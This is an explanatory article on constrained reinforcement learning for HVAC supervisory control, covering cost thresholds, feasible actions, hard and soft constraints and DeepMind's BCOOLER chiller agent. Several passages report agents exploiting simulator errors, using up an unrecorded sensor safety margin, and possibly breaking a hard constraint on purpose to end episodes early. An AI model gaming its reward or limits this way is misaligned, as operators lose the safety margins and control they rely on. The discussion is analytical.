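# Constrained reinforcement learning for choosing setpoints: cost thresholds, feasible actions, and hard and soft constraints

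## Setpoints and the agent that chooses them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, tries actions, receives a number after each one (the reward), and learns which actions bring the most reward over time. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent must also keep some other quantity within a limit. Cooling equipment suits this method well because it uses a lot of electricity, some of which could be saved, and the rooms it serves must not get too hot.

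In the arrangement described here the agent never moves a valve or a motor itself. It picks setpoints. A setpoint is a target value that a simpler automatic controller then tries to reach and hold: the number on a household thermostat, or the temperature at which a chiller should deliver its water. Engineers call this job supervisory control. Zhao, Gammulle and Fernando (2026), in *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?*, define it as the choice of setpoints and operating modes at intervals of minutes to hours, while local feedback loops do the tracking. (HVAC stands for heating, ventilation and air conditioning.)

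The local loop is usually a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. It compares a sensor reading with the setpoint and adjusts one piece of equipment based on the present error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that recommends a temperature for the water leaving a chiller. A PID controller then changes the compressor's speed until the sensor reads that temperature.

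*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four roles for a learning agent: it can tune a PID loop, replace it, work alongside a planner that uses an explicit model of the building, or sit above the loops and generate setpoints. Only the last is supervisory control. It leaves the fast, well-understood part of the job to conventional equipment, so the agent can set a target of 8 °C for the water but doesn't directly control whether the water reaches it.

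### The chiller plant

A chiller plant moves heat from a building to the outdoor air through two separate loops of water. The first loop carries chilled water to coils inside the building. Fans blow warm air across the coils, which cools the air and warms the water. The water then returns to the chiller, which works like a large refrigerator. Its compressor drives a refrigerant through a cycle that moves heat from the returning water into the second loop, called the condenser water. The condenser water flows to a cooling tower, where some of it evaporates and the rest cools. Pumps circulate the water in both loops, and the tower has its own fans.

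The lowest water temperature the tower can produce depends on the weather, specifically on the wet-bulb temperature, which is the lowest temperature that evaporation alone can reach. On cold days, some plants can switch off the compressors and use the tower for all the cooling.

Most plants run on rules that engineers wrote in advance. The industry calls these rules the Sequence of Operations (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*). They determine when each machine turns on and which setpoint it gets, and a computer called the building management system applies them. One common rule keeps the condenser water about 4 °C above the wet-bulb temperature. Another changes the chilled-water setpoint with the outdoor temperature.

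Such rules are coarse because there are so many alternatives. At one of the two sites where Luo and colleagues tested their agent, BCOOLER, the plant had twelve adjustable quantities, and a grid with only four values for each continuous one gives around ten million combinations. Coarse rules can still work well. Zhao and colleagues compared tuned rules with a near-optimal reference on small simulated plants. Without cold-water storage, the best rule fell short of the reference by 1.3% of energy use in one case and 0.18% in another. In live trials, BCOOLER achieved savings of about 9% and 13% against conventional control, so the room for improvement seems to vary considerably between plants.

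### A server room with five setpoints

Suppose a plant of this kind cools a server room. The air entering the servers must stay at or below 27 °C. Every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day, the agent picks one of five chilled-water setpoints: 6, 7, 8, 9 or 10 °C. The chiller's own controller holds the water at that temperature until the next decision. At a higher setpoint, the chiller uses less power but the room is warmer.

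The range is ordinary. Zhao and colleagues let their agent choose between 5.5 and 11 °C, and the chillers that BCOOLER controlled accepted 40 to 52 °F, or 4.4 to 11.1 °C. The 27 °C limit comes from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, which recommends 18 to 27 °C for air entering computer equipment. Servers do not fail at 28 °C. Van Geet and Sickinger (2024), in *Best Practices Guide for Energy-Efficient Data Center Design*, distinguish this recommended range, which aims at high reliability, from a wider allowable range over which manufacturers test that the equipment functions. For the most tightly controlled class of equipment, the allowable range runs up to 32 °C. In a letter to a European Commission official, ASHRAE (2025) pointed to reports of Facebook running at 29.4 °C and Microsoft at 35 °C in Dublin, but advised against a blanket increase. People set the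 27 °C limit with some margin below the temperatures at which equipment fails, so an agent could not discover it by waiting for servers to break.

Warmer chilled water saves power because it is closer in temperature to the condenser water. The smaller that difference, the more efficient the chiller, according to *WaterSense at Work*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency. Zhao and colleagues put the gain at roughly 3% per degree in the coefficient of performance, the heat a chiller removes per unit of electricity.

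The price of warmer water is that it can absorb less heat before it has to go back. Guo and Barooah (2025), in *A Central Chilled Water Plant Model for Designing Learning-Based Controllers*, write the most heat a cooling coil can take as

$$\dot q_{\max} = c\,\dot m\,(T_{\text{return,max}} - T_{\text{supply}}),$$

where $c$ is the specific heat of water, $\dot m$ the flow, and $T_{\text{return,max}}$ the warmest temperature at which the water may leave the coil, typically 12 to 15 °C. Take 15 °C. Water that arrives at 6 °C has nine degrees to give, and water that arrives at 10 °C has five. Simple arithmetic on these two relationships gives, for the five setpoints:

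| Chilled-water setpoint | Chiller power for the same cooling | Most heat the coil can take at full flow |
|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | 100% | 100% |
| 7 °C | 97% | 89% |
| 8 °C | 94% | 78% |
| 9 °C | 92% | 67% |
| 10 °C | 89% | 56% |

In a real plant, a local valve offsets much of the effect shown in the last column. When the water is warmer, the valve opens wider to let more through, which keeps the air at its own setpoint until the coil reaches capacity. The server room has no such valve, and its pumps and fans run at fixed speed, so every warmer setpoint warms the inlet air by an amount that depends on the weather and the server load.

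### States, actions and the value of an action

Reinforcement learning needs the problem stated as a Markov decision process, a standard form with five parts: the possible states, the possible actions, the reward, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a discount factor.

The state is what the agent knows when it decides. In the server room, that might be the inlet temperature, the outdoor temperature, the water temperature and the electrical load of the servers. Luo and colleagues used 50 of the 176 available sensor measurements and refreshed them every five minutes. The action is the setpoint, which is one of five values in the server room and a list of twelve numbers in BCOOLER. The transition function is the plant itself, along with the weather and the servers' activity. Nobody has to write this function down, because reinforcement learning works from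 observed sequences of state, action, reward and next state. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, names this as the main difference from classical dynamic programming, which requires the transition function in advance.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Real sensor readings satisfy this only approximately, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge about their own. For example, walls and floors store heat that the listed thermometers may not measure.

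A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. "Choose 10 °C if the inlet air is below 25 °C, otherwise choose 7 °C" is a policy, and so is the Sequence of Operations. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of all the rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t.$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step considered and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With decisions every 15 minutes and $\gamma = 0.99$, energy used at this time tomorrow counts for 38% as much as energy used now. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it counts for about 0.004% as much, so in practice the agent plans a few hours ahead. Discounting is optional when the horizon is finite. Luo and colleagues instead averaged power over a fixed 15-minute window, partly because facility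 managers found that easier to understand.

Looking ahead matters because a plant carries its past with it. In one of Zhao and colleagues' simulated cases, electricity cost 0.08 Australian dollars per kilowatt-hour at midday and 0.48 in the evening. The agent learned to overcool the building at midday and let it warm up through the expensive hours, which looks like waste to anyone who judges each hour by itself. (A hand-tuned rule with the same strategy saved about twice as much. The stored cold was only partly visible in the agent's state, which may be why.)

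The action-value function, or Q function, is the tool that takes such later effects into account. For a policy $\pi$,

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{k=0}^{T-t} \gamma^k r_{t+k} \,\middle|\, s_t = s,\ a_t = a\right].$$

$Q(s, a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ now and follows $\pi$ from then on. If the reward is minus the energy used, then $Q(s, 8\,°\mathrm{C})$ is minus the discounted energy the plant is expected to use after the agent chooses 8 °C in state $s$. An agent with good estimates of Q can compare the five values and choose the action with the largest. If the estimates are right, doing this in every state gives a new policy at least as good as the old one. The agent can then estimate Q for the new policy and repeat.

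### Why saving energy pulls towards the limit

Energy consumption is a natural basis for the reward because meters already record it, it comes in a single unit, and the operator wants less of it. Luo and colleagues set the reward to the negative of the plant's total energy consumption in each five-minute step.

One practical drawback is that most of a plant's energy use depends on how much heat the building produces, and the part the controller can influence is typically ten to a thousand times smaller. Zhao and colleagues therefore subtracted the energy a reference controller would have used under the same load and weather. The subtraction leaves the best policy unchanged, and their agent for condenser water did not learn without it.

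The more serious problem is that this reward doesn't include temperature. In every state of the server room, 10 °C water costs less than 9 °C water, which costs less than 8 °C water. The policy with the highest return therefore chooses 10 °C at all 96 decisions, whether the inlet air is at 22 °C or 31 °C. Undercooling even appears efficient, because the plant uses no electricity on heat it fails to remove. Zhao and colleagues had a related problem. Whenever their simulator contained a physically impossible source of free cooling, the agent quickly found and exploited it. They caught these errors by reporting how much of the required cooling each controller failed to deliver.

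Adding a limit brings the agent back to 27 °C, but no lower. If every extra degree saves power, the permitted setpoint that uses the least power is the warmest one. BCOOLER sometimes behaved this way, pushing the supply water as warm as its 45 °F (7.2 °C) limit allowed. The sensor inside the chiller read 2 °F higher than the sensor used for the limit, so a 45 °F setpoint produced 43 °F water. The agent learned from the data that a 47 °F setpoint would produce water at exactly 45 °F. This was clever and broke no rule, but it used up a safety margin that nobody had known about.

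Human operators also tend to choose setpoints close to the limit. ENERGY STAR's *How to Balance Ambient Data Center Setpoints with IT Equipment Energy Use* cites savings of up to 4% on cooling costs for each degree of warmer inlet air. Van Geet and Sickinger advise keeping the hottest intake as close to 80 °F (26.7 °C) as possible, but suggest a setpoint of 77 to 79 °F to leave room for error. In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026), the conventional controller heats a house to just 0.2 °C above the lower comfort bound. In these cases, though, a person chose the margin. An energy reward gives the agent no incentive to keep one, and a room held exactly at its limit will cross it whenever the servers get busier than expected.

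The energy reward does not favor warmer setpoints equally in every system. In Zhao and colleagues' chilled-water case, warmer water needed a larger flow, and pump power rises with roughly the cube of the flow. Above about 8 °C, the pump was at full speed and the air fans had to work harder too. The best setpoint fell from about 7.75 °C at light load to about 5.6 °C at heavy load, so the energy reward alone favored colder water when the building was hottest. Warmer air can also increase the power used by server fans. Van Geet and Sickinger give an example in which raising the inlet air from 77 °F to 91 °F more than doubles fan power, though they add that the savings on cooling are usually much larger. A reward calculated from the chiller plant's meters would not include the server fans' power. With fixed pumps and fans, the server room has none of these offsetting increases in power.

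Something besides the energy reward must therefore keep the inlet air at or below 27 °C. The usual formalism is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a separate cost and an upper limit on it. Any method must determine which of the five setpoints the agent may choose in the current state. All five may be acceptable on a winter night with idle servers, but perhaps only 6 and 7 °C are on a hot afternoon at full load.

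Any answer to that rests on data or a simulator, and both cover a limited range of conditions. Guo and Barooah cut the condenser-water flow in a widely used chiller model to a tenth of its normal value. The model predicted return water at 90 °C, although no real chiller would behave that way and the water must stay below 48.9 °C to avoid damaging pipes and towers. Conventional rules can keep to the range where the model is sound, but a learning agent may explore beyond it. Real plants also change as heat exchangers foul and sensors drift. We therefore need to know which setpoints the agent may choose, and whether that answer still holds in conditions the agent has never seen.

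## How a cost and a threshold make a constraint

Because the energy reward leaves out temperature, the designer adds a second number at every step, the cost. For the server room, a natural cost is the number of degrees by which the inlet air exceeds 27 °C:

$$c_t = \max(x_t - 27,\ 0),$$

where $x_t$ is the inlet temperature at step $t$. A reading of 26 °C costs 0 and a reading of 28 °C costs 1. The agent still looks for the highest expected return, but only among policies whose expected total cost is no larger than a threshold $d$:

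$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t c_t\right]\le d.$$

A Markov decision process with a threshold on a cost is called a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* is the standard reference. A plant usually has several limits, and *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) defines the problem with a list of cost functions, each with its own threshold. BCOOLER had 24 limits on sensor readings and 59 on setpoints.

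The constraint applies to the expected cost, an average over all the runs a policy could produce, so a policy can satisfy it even if some runs exceed the threshold. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that holding the water at 8 °C all day has a cost of 0, that holding it at 9 °C has a cost of 1 degree-step (one degree over the limit for one 15-minute step), and that $d$ is 0.5. An agent that tosses a coin each morning to choose between the two has an expected cost of 0.5. It satisfies the constraint and uses less energy than an agent that always chooses 8 °C, but the room gets too hot on half of all days.

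Averaging also makes the CMDP mathematically convenient. Over a long run, the expected cost is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of each pair's cost times the share of time the policy spends on it. A limit on the expected cost is therefore a linear inequality in those shares, although not in the policy itself, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. Linear constraints are the easiest kind to optimise under, which helps explain why so much work uses this form even when an operator would want something stricter.

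### Feasible policies and feasible actions

A threshold can apply to a whole run or to a single decision. In the CMDP it applies to whole runs, so it separates feasible policies from infeasible ones. In Sanchez and Cai's *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Building Demand Response*, for example, the agent picks a room's temperature setpoint every 15 minutes, the cost is the number of degrees outside a comfort band, and the discounted total must average no more than 0.1. This constraint doesn't test individual setpoints. In the server room, a feasible policy could choose 10 °C water on a hot afternoon and let the inlet air reach 28 °C, as long as enough other runs stayed cool to keep the average within the threshold.

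The alternative is to apply a threshold $u$ to each action in the current state:

$$A_{\text{feasible}}(s) = \{\,a : \hat{c}(s,a) \le u\,\}.$$

Here $\hat{c}(s,a)$ is the predicted outcome of taking action $a$ in state $s$, such as the inlet temperature over the next hour. Comparing this prediction with the threshold for each action gives a list of permitted setpoints, which can change from one decision to the next. BCOOLER, for example, discarded the candidate actions that it predicted would break a limit at each decision and chose among the rest.

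If every action keeps the inlet air at or below 27 °C, each run has a cost of zero and the policy meets any run-level threshold. But a policy can meet a run-level threshold even if some of its actions let the air exceed 27 °C. A run-level threshold also can't be reused as the threshold for each decision. A limit of 0.5 degree-steps per day is strict, but allowing 0.5 at each of the day's 96 decisions would permit 48. Dividing the daily limit evenly would allow about 0.005 degrees per decision, and the agent could no longer reserve its allowance for the hour when exceeding 27 °C would save the most energy.

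Kushwaha and Biron define a feasible action as one that satisfies all its constraints, but their next formula constrains only whole runs, which makes the term confusing. They warn that this formula is weaker than a limit at every step, and that many CMDP algorithms constrain the expected cost without guaranteeing anything about an individual run.

### Eight readings under different constraints

Suppose the server room's inlet sensor gives these eight readings over two hours: 25, 26, 26, 28, 26, 25, 25 and 25 °C. Whether the room kept to its 27 °C limit depends on the form of the constraint. For now, assume the policy produces only this run, so each expectation is the value for these readings. $N$ is the number of readings, and $\mathbf{1}[x_t>27]$ is 1 when the reading $x_t$ is above 27 °C and 0 otherwise.

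| Constraint | Formula | Value here | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean temperature | $\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_t x_t\right] \le 27$ | 25.75 °C | passes |
| Share of time in breach | $\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \mathbf{1}[x_t>27]\right] \le 0.15$ | 12.5% | passes |
| Summed excess | $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \max(x_t-27,0)\right] \le 0.5$ | 1 degree-step | fails |
| Maximum over the horizon | $\max_t x_t \le 27$ | 28 °C | fails |
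| Limit at every step | $x_t \le 27$ for all $t$ | 28 °C at the fourth reading | fails |

*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a limit cumulative if it applies to a sum or a mean, and instantaneous if it must hold at each time step. Limits on the mean, the share and the summed excess are cumulative.

The last two rows of the table agree because both cover the same eight readings, but they can differ in practice. If the designer limits the expected maximum, a day that peaks at 25 °C and a day that peaks at 29 °C pass because their peaks average 27 °C. A maximum is also less convenient than a sum because you can't compute it by adding up a contribution from each step.

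A limit at every step can be rewritten as a cumulative one. *FISAR* (2020) does this by assigning a cost of 1 to each step that breaches the limit and 0 to every other step, then adding up the costs over a finite run without discounting. If the threshold on the expected total is zero, the probability of a breach is zero, because the total can never be negative. If the threshold is 0.1, the chance of at least one breach in a run is at most 10%. The CMDP can therefore express a very strict limit, but a learning algorithm may not be able to meet it.

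Over many days, the spread of the daily summed excess $D$ matters as well as its average. For example, over 100 days, policy A might have no breach on 95 days and $D = 8$ degree-steps on each of the other five, while policy B has $D = 0.4$ degree-steps every day. Both average 0.4, so both satisfy a threshold of 0.5 on the expected sum.

A chance constraint limits how often the total may exceed the threshold:

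$$P(D > d) \le \alpha.$$

With $d = 0.5$, policy A exceeds the threshold on 5% of days and policy B never does, so a tolerance of $\alpha = 1\%$ would exclude A. But this constraint doesn't depend on how far over the threshold a day goes. If A's bad days reached 80 degree-steps instead of 8, the probability of exceeding the threshold would still be 5%.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes account of size. At the 95% level, it is the average cost of the worst 5% of runs:

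$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.95}(D)=\min_{z}\left\{z+\tfrac{1}{0.05}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(D-z)^+\big]\right\}\le d,$$

where $(D-z)^+$ is the amount by which $D$ exceeds $z$, or zero if it doesn't. The value of $z$ that gives the minimum marks where the worst 5% begins. For policy A, CVaR is 8. For policy B it is 0.4.

"CVaR" doesn't always refer to the same quantity, so it helps to check the formula. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) uses the name for a constraint of the form $\mathbb{E}[(D-d)^+] \le \beta$, which limits the expected excess over a fixed budget. Policy A scores 0.375 by that formula, because its five bad days each exceed the budget by 7.5 and the excess is averaged over all 100 days. An operator who asks for a "CVaR" of at most 0.5 would therefore accept policy A under this definition but reject it under the standard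 one.

A CVaR bound can apply at every decision period instead of over a whole run, as it does in *Measurized Markov Decision Processes* (2024). Kushwaha and Biron write a chance constraint as the probability that the system stays in its safe states at all times, so a single breach of any size makes the run fail.

### Choosing the cost and the threshold

The designer can count breaches or measure their size. Counting treats 27.1 °C and 38 °C alike, so if the fourth reading had been 38 °C, the share in breach would still be 12.5% and would still pass. Measuring size can let small, constant breaches pass. Eight readings of 27.05 °C add up to 0.4 degree-steps, which is under a threshold of 0.5 even though the room was over its limit the whole time. A CMDP can have several costs, so a designer can use one of each.

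Using the temperature itself as the cost is worse than either, because cool readings then cancel hot ones. For example, seven readings of 25 °C and one of 41 °C average exactly 27 °C. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning* assumes that costs are never negative, and notes that adding a constant to both the cost and the threshold can always ensure this. Adding a constant doesn't stop the cancelling, but using $\max(x_t - 27, 0)$ as the cost does, because a reading of 20 °C then counts the same as one of 27 °C.

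The limit used to calculate the cost can change with the time of day. Sanchez and Cai's comfort band is 21.5 to 23.5 °C when the building is occupied and 20.5 to 24.5 °C otherwise, so a room at 24 °C has a cost of half a degree at noon and zero at midnight.

The length of the horizon can determine whether the constraint is met. One of the eight readings over two hours is a breach, or 12.5%, which is within the 15% threshold. Over the first hour alone the share is 25%, which exceeds it. Over a full day with no other breach it is about 1%. When the agent is predicting ahead, the horizon must also be long enough for the setpoint to take effect. If the room needs an hour to warm up, an agent that predicts only 15 minutes ahead will accept a setpoint that leads to a breach later. For this reason, Luo and colleagues used separate horizons for energy and for the limits on sensor readings. In their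 plants, a change in the water's flow rate took effect within about five minutes, while the order in which the chillers switched on mattered over weeks.

Discounting makes a later breach count for less than an earlier one, so it makes sense for an energy bill but may not suit a temperature limit. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the breach at the fourth reading adds $0.9^3 = 0.73$ to the discounted cost, which exceeds a threshold of 0.5. If the same 28 °C reading came at the end of the two hours, it would add only $0.9^7 = 0.48$ and pass, though the servers would get just as hot for just as long. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) discounts costs in its CVaR problem, which is meant for finance and marketing, but not in its chance-constrained problem, on the grounds that in engineering a future threat often matters as much as a present one.

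Discounting also makes the threshold harder to interpret. A steady cost of $c$ per step adds up over a long run to $c/(1-\gamma)$, so a threshold of 0.5 allows an average excess of 0.05 degrees per step when $\gamma = 0.9$ but only 0.005 when $\gamma = 0.99$. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 to make the agent plan further ahead therefore makes the temperature limit ten times stricter, even if the threshold stays at 0.5.

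Units can cause the same kind of accident. Fifteen minutes at 28 °C is 1 degree-step with 15-minute readings and 3 with 5-minute readings. It is 0.25 degree-hours either way, which is a good reason to state the threshold in degree-hours and convert it to degree-steps.

The agent's threshold can also be stricter than the operator's limit, which helps because the agent tends to use up whatever it is allowed. During training, Sanchez and Cai's agent settled near its threshold of 0.1, and its small breaches helped it achieve a lower electricity bill than a benchmark controller with a perfect weather forecast. In the server room, the designer could start counting cost at 26.5 °C instead of 27 °C, or keep the 27 °C starting point and lower the budget from 0.5 to 0.3 degree-steps. Only the first option gives the agent a signal before the room exceeds its real limit, because under the second the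 cost stays at zero up to 27 °C.

Setting the budget to zero looks like the safest choice, but Sanchez and Cai warn that a threshold too close to zero could make training unstable, and recommend a small positive one. When each decision has its own check, the margin can vary with how uncertain the prediction is. Luo and colleagues required

$$\mu + \alpha\sigma \le u,$$

where $\mu$ is the average prediction of several neural networks, $\sigma$ measures how much they disagree and $\alpha$ sets the degree of caution. If $\mu$ is 26.6 °C, $\sigma$ is 0.3 and the limit is 27 °C, the setpoint passes with $\alpha = 1$ and fails with $\alpha = 2$.

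### What "hard" and "soft" mean

An engineer who calls a limit hard may mean that a breach would be serious, that the controller blocks any action that would cause a breach, or that someone has proved that no breach can happen. A limit can meet one of these definitions without meeting all three, and much of the disagreement in the literature comes from authors using different definitions.

In *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems*, Mballo, Lee and Tomlin (2025) start from the consequences of exceeding a limit. Some limits are soft by nature. For example, a driver can exceed a battery's recommended charge range for a while, but the battery will age faster. They distinguish these from hard limits that engineers loosen because the controller's optimisation problem otherwise has no solution. Engineers usually do this with a slack variable,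 an extra term that allows the limit to be exceeded with a penalty.

For limits that are soft by nature, they set a budget on the time in breach:

$$\int_t^{\tau} \mathbf{1}[\text{soft limit broken at time } s]\,ds \le Q.$$

Here $t$ is the start, $\tau$ is the moment the system reaches its target and $Q$ is the time budget. With $Q$ at 18 minutes, a server room that spent 15 minutes at 28 °C would satisfy the constraint. Mballo and colleagues prove that setting $Q = 0$ recovers the ordinary problem, where the limit must always hold. They also require the system to stay within the budget under the worst disturbance in their model. The limit is therefore soft, but the guarantee that the system stays within its budget is as strong as the guarantee for a hard limit.

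Chervonyi and colleagues also divide limits by what happens after a breach, this time in a simulator. Breaking a hard constraint ends the episode, as if the facility had taken back control from the agent, while breaking a soft one can reduce the reward. The soft range sits inside the hard range, so the server room might have a soft upper limit at 27 °C and a hard one at 32 °C, the top of ASHRAE's allowable range. In one task, switching on either none or all three of the available chillers broke a hard constraint. The agent was still able to do this and had to learn from the lost reward to avoid it.

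Whether that works depends on the reward. Theirs is

$$r = \frac{1}{W/\alpha + 1},$$

where $W$ is the plant's power and $\alpha$ is now a scaling constant. It is always positive. At 1,000 kW with $\alpha = 1{,}000$ the agent earns 0.5 per step, so an agent that gets itself thrown out after the first of ten steps loses 4.5. With the reward from BCOOLER, minus the energy used, the same rule could backfire. Every further step would bring a negative reward, so ending the episode early would raise the return, and the agent could learn to break the hard constraint on purpose unless the designer added a penalty for it.

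*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) classifies methods by what they guarantee. It reserves "hard" for methods that let the agent take only verified actions, both during and after training. Methods that rely on probabilities form a middle class. The paper groups constrained reinforcement learning with the soft constraints, because the agent can try any action in any state and becomes safer only as it learns. Kushwaha and Biron likewise place Lagrangian methods, which solve a CMDP by adjusting a weight on the cost, towards the soft end of a continuum.

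Sanchez and Cai describe the same family of methods as handling constraints "explicitly". There is no real contradiction. Their comparison is with agents that subtract a penalty for discomfort from the reward, where the designer has to guess how many dollars a degree is worth. A threshold in degrees is certainly more explicit than that. Krasowski and colleagues are comparing it with a check on every action, and next to that a limit on an average is soft. (*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* uses "explicit" for something else again: a constraint with a formula that one can evaluate directly, such as "the setpoint is between 6 and 10 °C". The inlet-temperature limit is implicit in that sense, since the agent needs a model to tell which setpoints satisfy it.)

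BCOOLER's limits on sensor readings don't fit neatly as either hard or soft constraints. The facilities tolerated small breaches, which suggests a soft constraint, but Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get anyone to name a penalty for them. They also couldn't guarantee that future readings would meet a hard constraint. They settled on checking every candidate action against a prediction, which keeps the readings within the limits if the prediction is right.

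| Limit | What a breach means | How the method enforces the limit | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hard" limits in Chervonyi and colleagues' simulator | The episode ends | The agent learns from lost reward | Nothing |
| Comfort band of Sanchez and Cai | Discomfort | A threshold on the expected total | No limit on any single run |
| Sensor limits of Luo and colleagues | Tolerable if small | A check on each candidate action | Compliance if the predictions are right |
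| Soft limits of Mballo and colleagues | Wear or extra expense | A budget on time in breach | Compliance under the worst disturbance in the model |
| Limits in Krasowski and colleagues' provably safe methods | Possibly disaster | Only verified actions reach the system | Compliance at every step if the model covers the real system |

From here on, "hard" and "soft" describe how a limit is enforced. A hard constraint must hold at every step, and the controller enforces it on each action before carrying the action out. A soft constraint allows some breaches, which the designer penalises or limits with a budget. The constraint in a CMDP with a positive threshold is therefore soft, however well the agent keeps to it.

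The choice between hard and soft constraints depends partly on the harm a breach would do and partly on what the designer knows about the system. Kushwaha and Biron recommend hard constraints where a single breach would be catastrophic, and soft ones for preferences and for breaches from which the system can recover. Krasowski and colleagues add that soft methods need no explicit model of the system, whereas theirs can't work without one. The server room's 27 °C limit could be hard or soft. Servers survive a short spell at 28 °C, so a budget would be defensible, but an operator who has promised a customer 27 °C may want a check on every setpoint.

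## Choosing among candidate setpoints with learned predictions

To check a setpoint before using it, a controller needs a prediction of what the setpoint will do. BCOOLER, which DeepMind and Google built and tested with Trane, a supplier of building management systems, takes its predictions from neural networks trained on the plant's own records. Every five minutes it goes through four steps:

1. It lists around 100,000 candidate actions, all within the 59 limits on the setpoints themselves.
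2. For each candidate, it predicts the plant's energy use and the most extreme value that each of the 24 limited sensor readings will reach.
3. It drops every candidate for which a predicted extreme, plus a margin for uncertainty, goes past its limit.
4. It usually sends the plant the remaining candidate with the lowest predicted energy use. One time in twenty it draws a remaining candidate at random, to collect more varied data.

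All of this has to fit into about a minute, or the sensor readings behind the decision are out of date.

### From ten million combinations to one

An action has twelve parts, including the chilled-water temperatures, the flow of condenser water and the number of pumps and cooling towers in use. Luo and colleagues built each candidate one part at a time to avoid scoring all ten million combinations on the coarse grid. As soon as a partial combination breaks a setpoint limit, the program drops it and every candidate that would contain it. Around 100,000 candidates usually remain, and if there are more, the program keeps a random sample of about that size. Most of the trial values lie close to the current setting and a few lie further away, so the agent can make both fine adjustments and larger ones.

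An ensemble of ten neural networks then makes predictions for each candidate. The networks have the same structure but start from different random weights and are trained on the same data in different orders. Each network takes in 50 sensor readings and the twelve parts of the candidate action, and returns 25 numbers, one for energy and one for each sensor that has a limit. The mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the ten predictions go into the test $\mu + \alpha\sigma \le u$ from the previous section, which BCOOLER applied with $\alpha = 1$.

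The disagreement between the networks also affects the final choice. In an ordinary decision, the agent picks the candidate with the smallest $\mu_E + \alpha\sigma_E$, where $E$ stands for energy, so it avoids savings that the networks disagree about. In an exploratory decision the sign changes, and each candidate gets the score $-\mu_E + \alpha\sigma_E$. The agent then draws candidate $i$ with probability

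$$P(a_i) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\text{score}_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta\,\text{score}_j}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ concentrates the draw on the highest scores. Uncertainty about energy now makes a candidate more attractive, because trying it will produce useful data. Uncertainty about a limit still counts against it. The draw includes only candidates that passed the filter, so the agent experiments with energy use while staying within the limits, provided the predictions are right.

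### The five setpoints

The server room has only five candidates, so the whole calculation fits in a table. Suppose the networks make these predictions on a hot afternoon:

| Setpoint | Power | Predicted peak inlet temperature $\mu$ | Deviation $\sigma$ | $\mu + \sigma$ | $\mu + 2\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | 120 kW | 24.0 °C | 0.2 | 24.2 | 24.4 |
| 7 °C | 112 kW | 24.8 °C | 0.2 | 25.0 | 25.2 |
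| 8 °C | 105 kW | 25.6 °C | 0.3 | 25.9 | 26.2 |
| 9 °C | 99 kW | 26.4 °C | 0.5 | 26.9 | 27.4 |
| 10 °C | 94 kW | 27.3 °C | 1.0 | 28.3 | 29.3 |

(Power falls by more than 3% per degree here because the pumps run at fixed speed. Warmer water removes less heat from the room, so the chiller has less work to do.)

With $\alpha = 0$, the filter uses only the average prediction. It removes 10 °C, and the agent chooses 9 °C because that setpoint uses the least power of the four remaining. With $\alpha = 1$, the agent still chooses 9 °C, which passes narrowly at 26.9 °C. But 9 °C fails at 27.4 °C with $\alpha = 2$, so the agent chooses 8 °C. The choice changes at $\alpha = 1.2$, where the margin equals the 0.6 °C gap between the average prediction for 9 °C and the limit.

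The more cautious choice uses 6 kW more power, or 144 kWh more energy if the same conditions lasted all day. It lowers the predicted peak from 26.4 to 25.6 °C, and the networks' predictions of that peak differ less. The method doesn't determine whether these benefits justify the extra energy, so someone has to choose $\alpha$, much as they would a threshold.

Exploration would change about five of the day's 96 decisions. If the networks' power predictions agree and the score is in kilowatts, BCOOLER's value of $\beta = 0.01$ gives the four setpoints that pass at $\alpha = 1$ nearly equal probabilities of 22%, 24%, 26% and 28%, from coldest to warmest. At $\beta = 0.1$, 9 °C would be chosen about half the time.

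### Where the predictions come from

The networks learn to predict a peak from past decisions, each labelled with the peak that followed it. The eight readings in the previous section were 25, 26, 26, 28, 26, 25, 25 and 25 °C. If the prediction window is an hour, the label for the first reading is 28, the highest of the first four, and the label for the fifth is 26. For a lower limit, such as a minimum flow, the label is the lowest reading in the window. BCOOLER used a 15-minute window.

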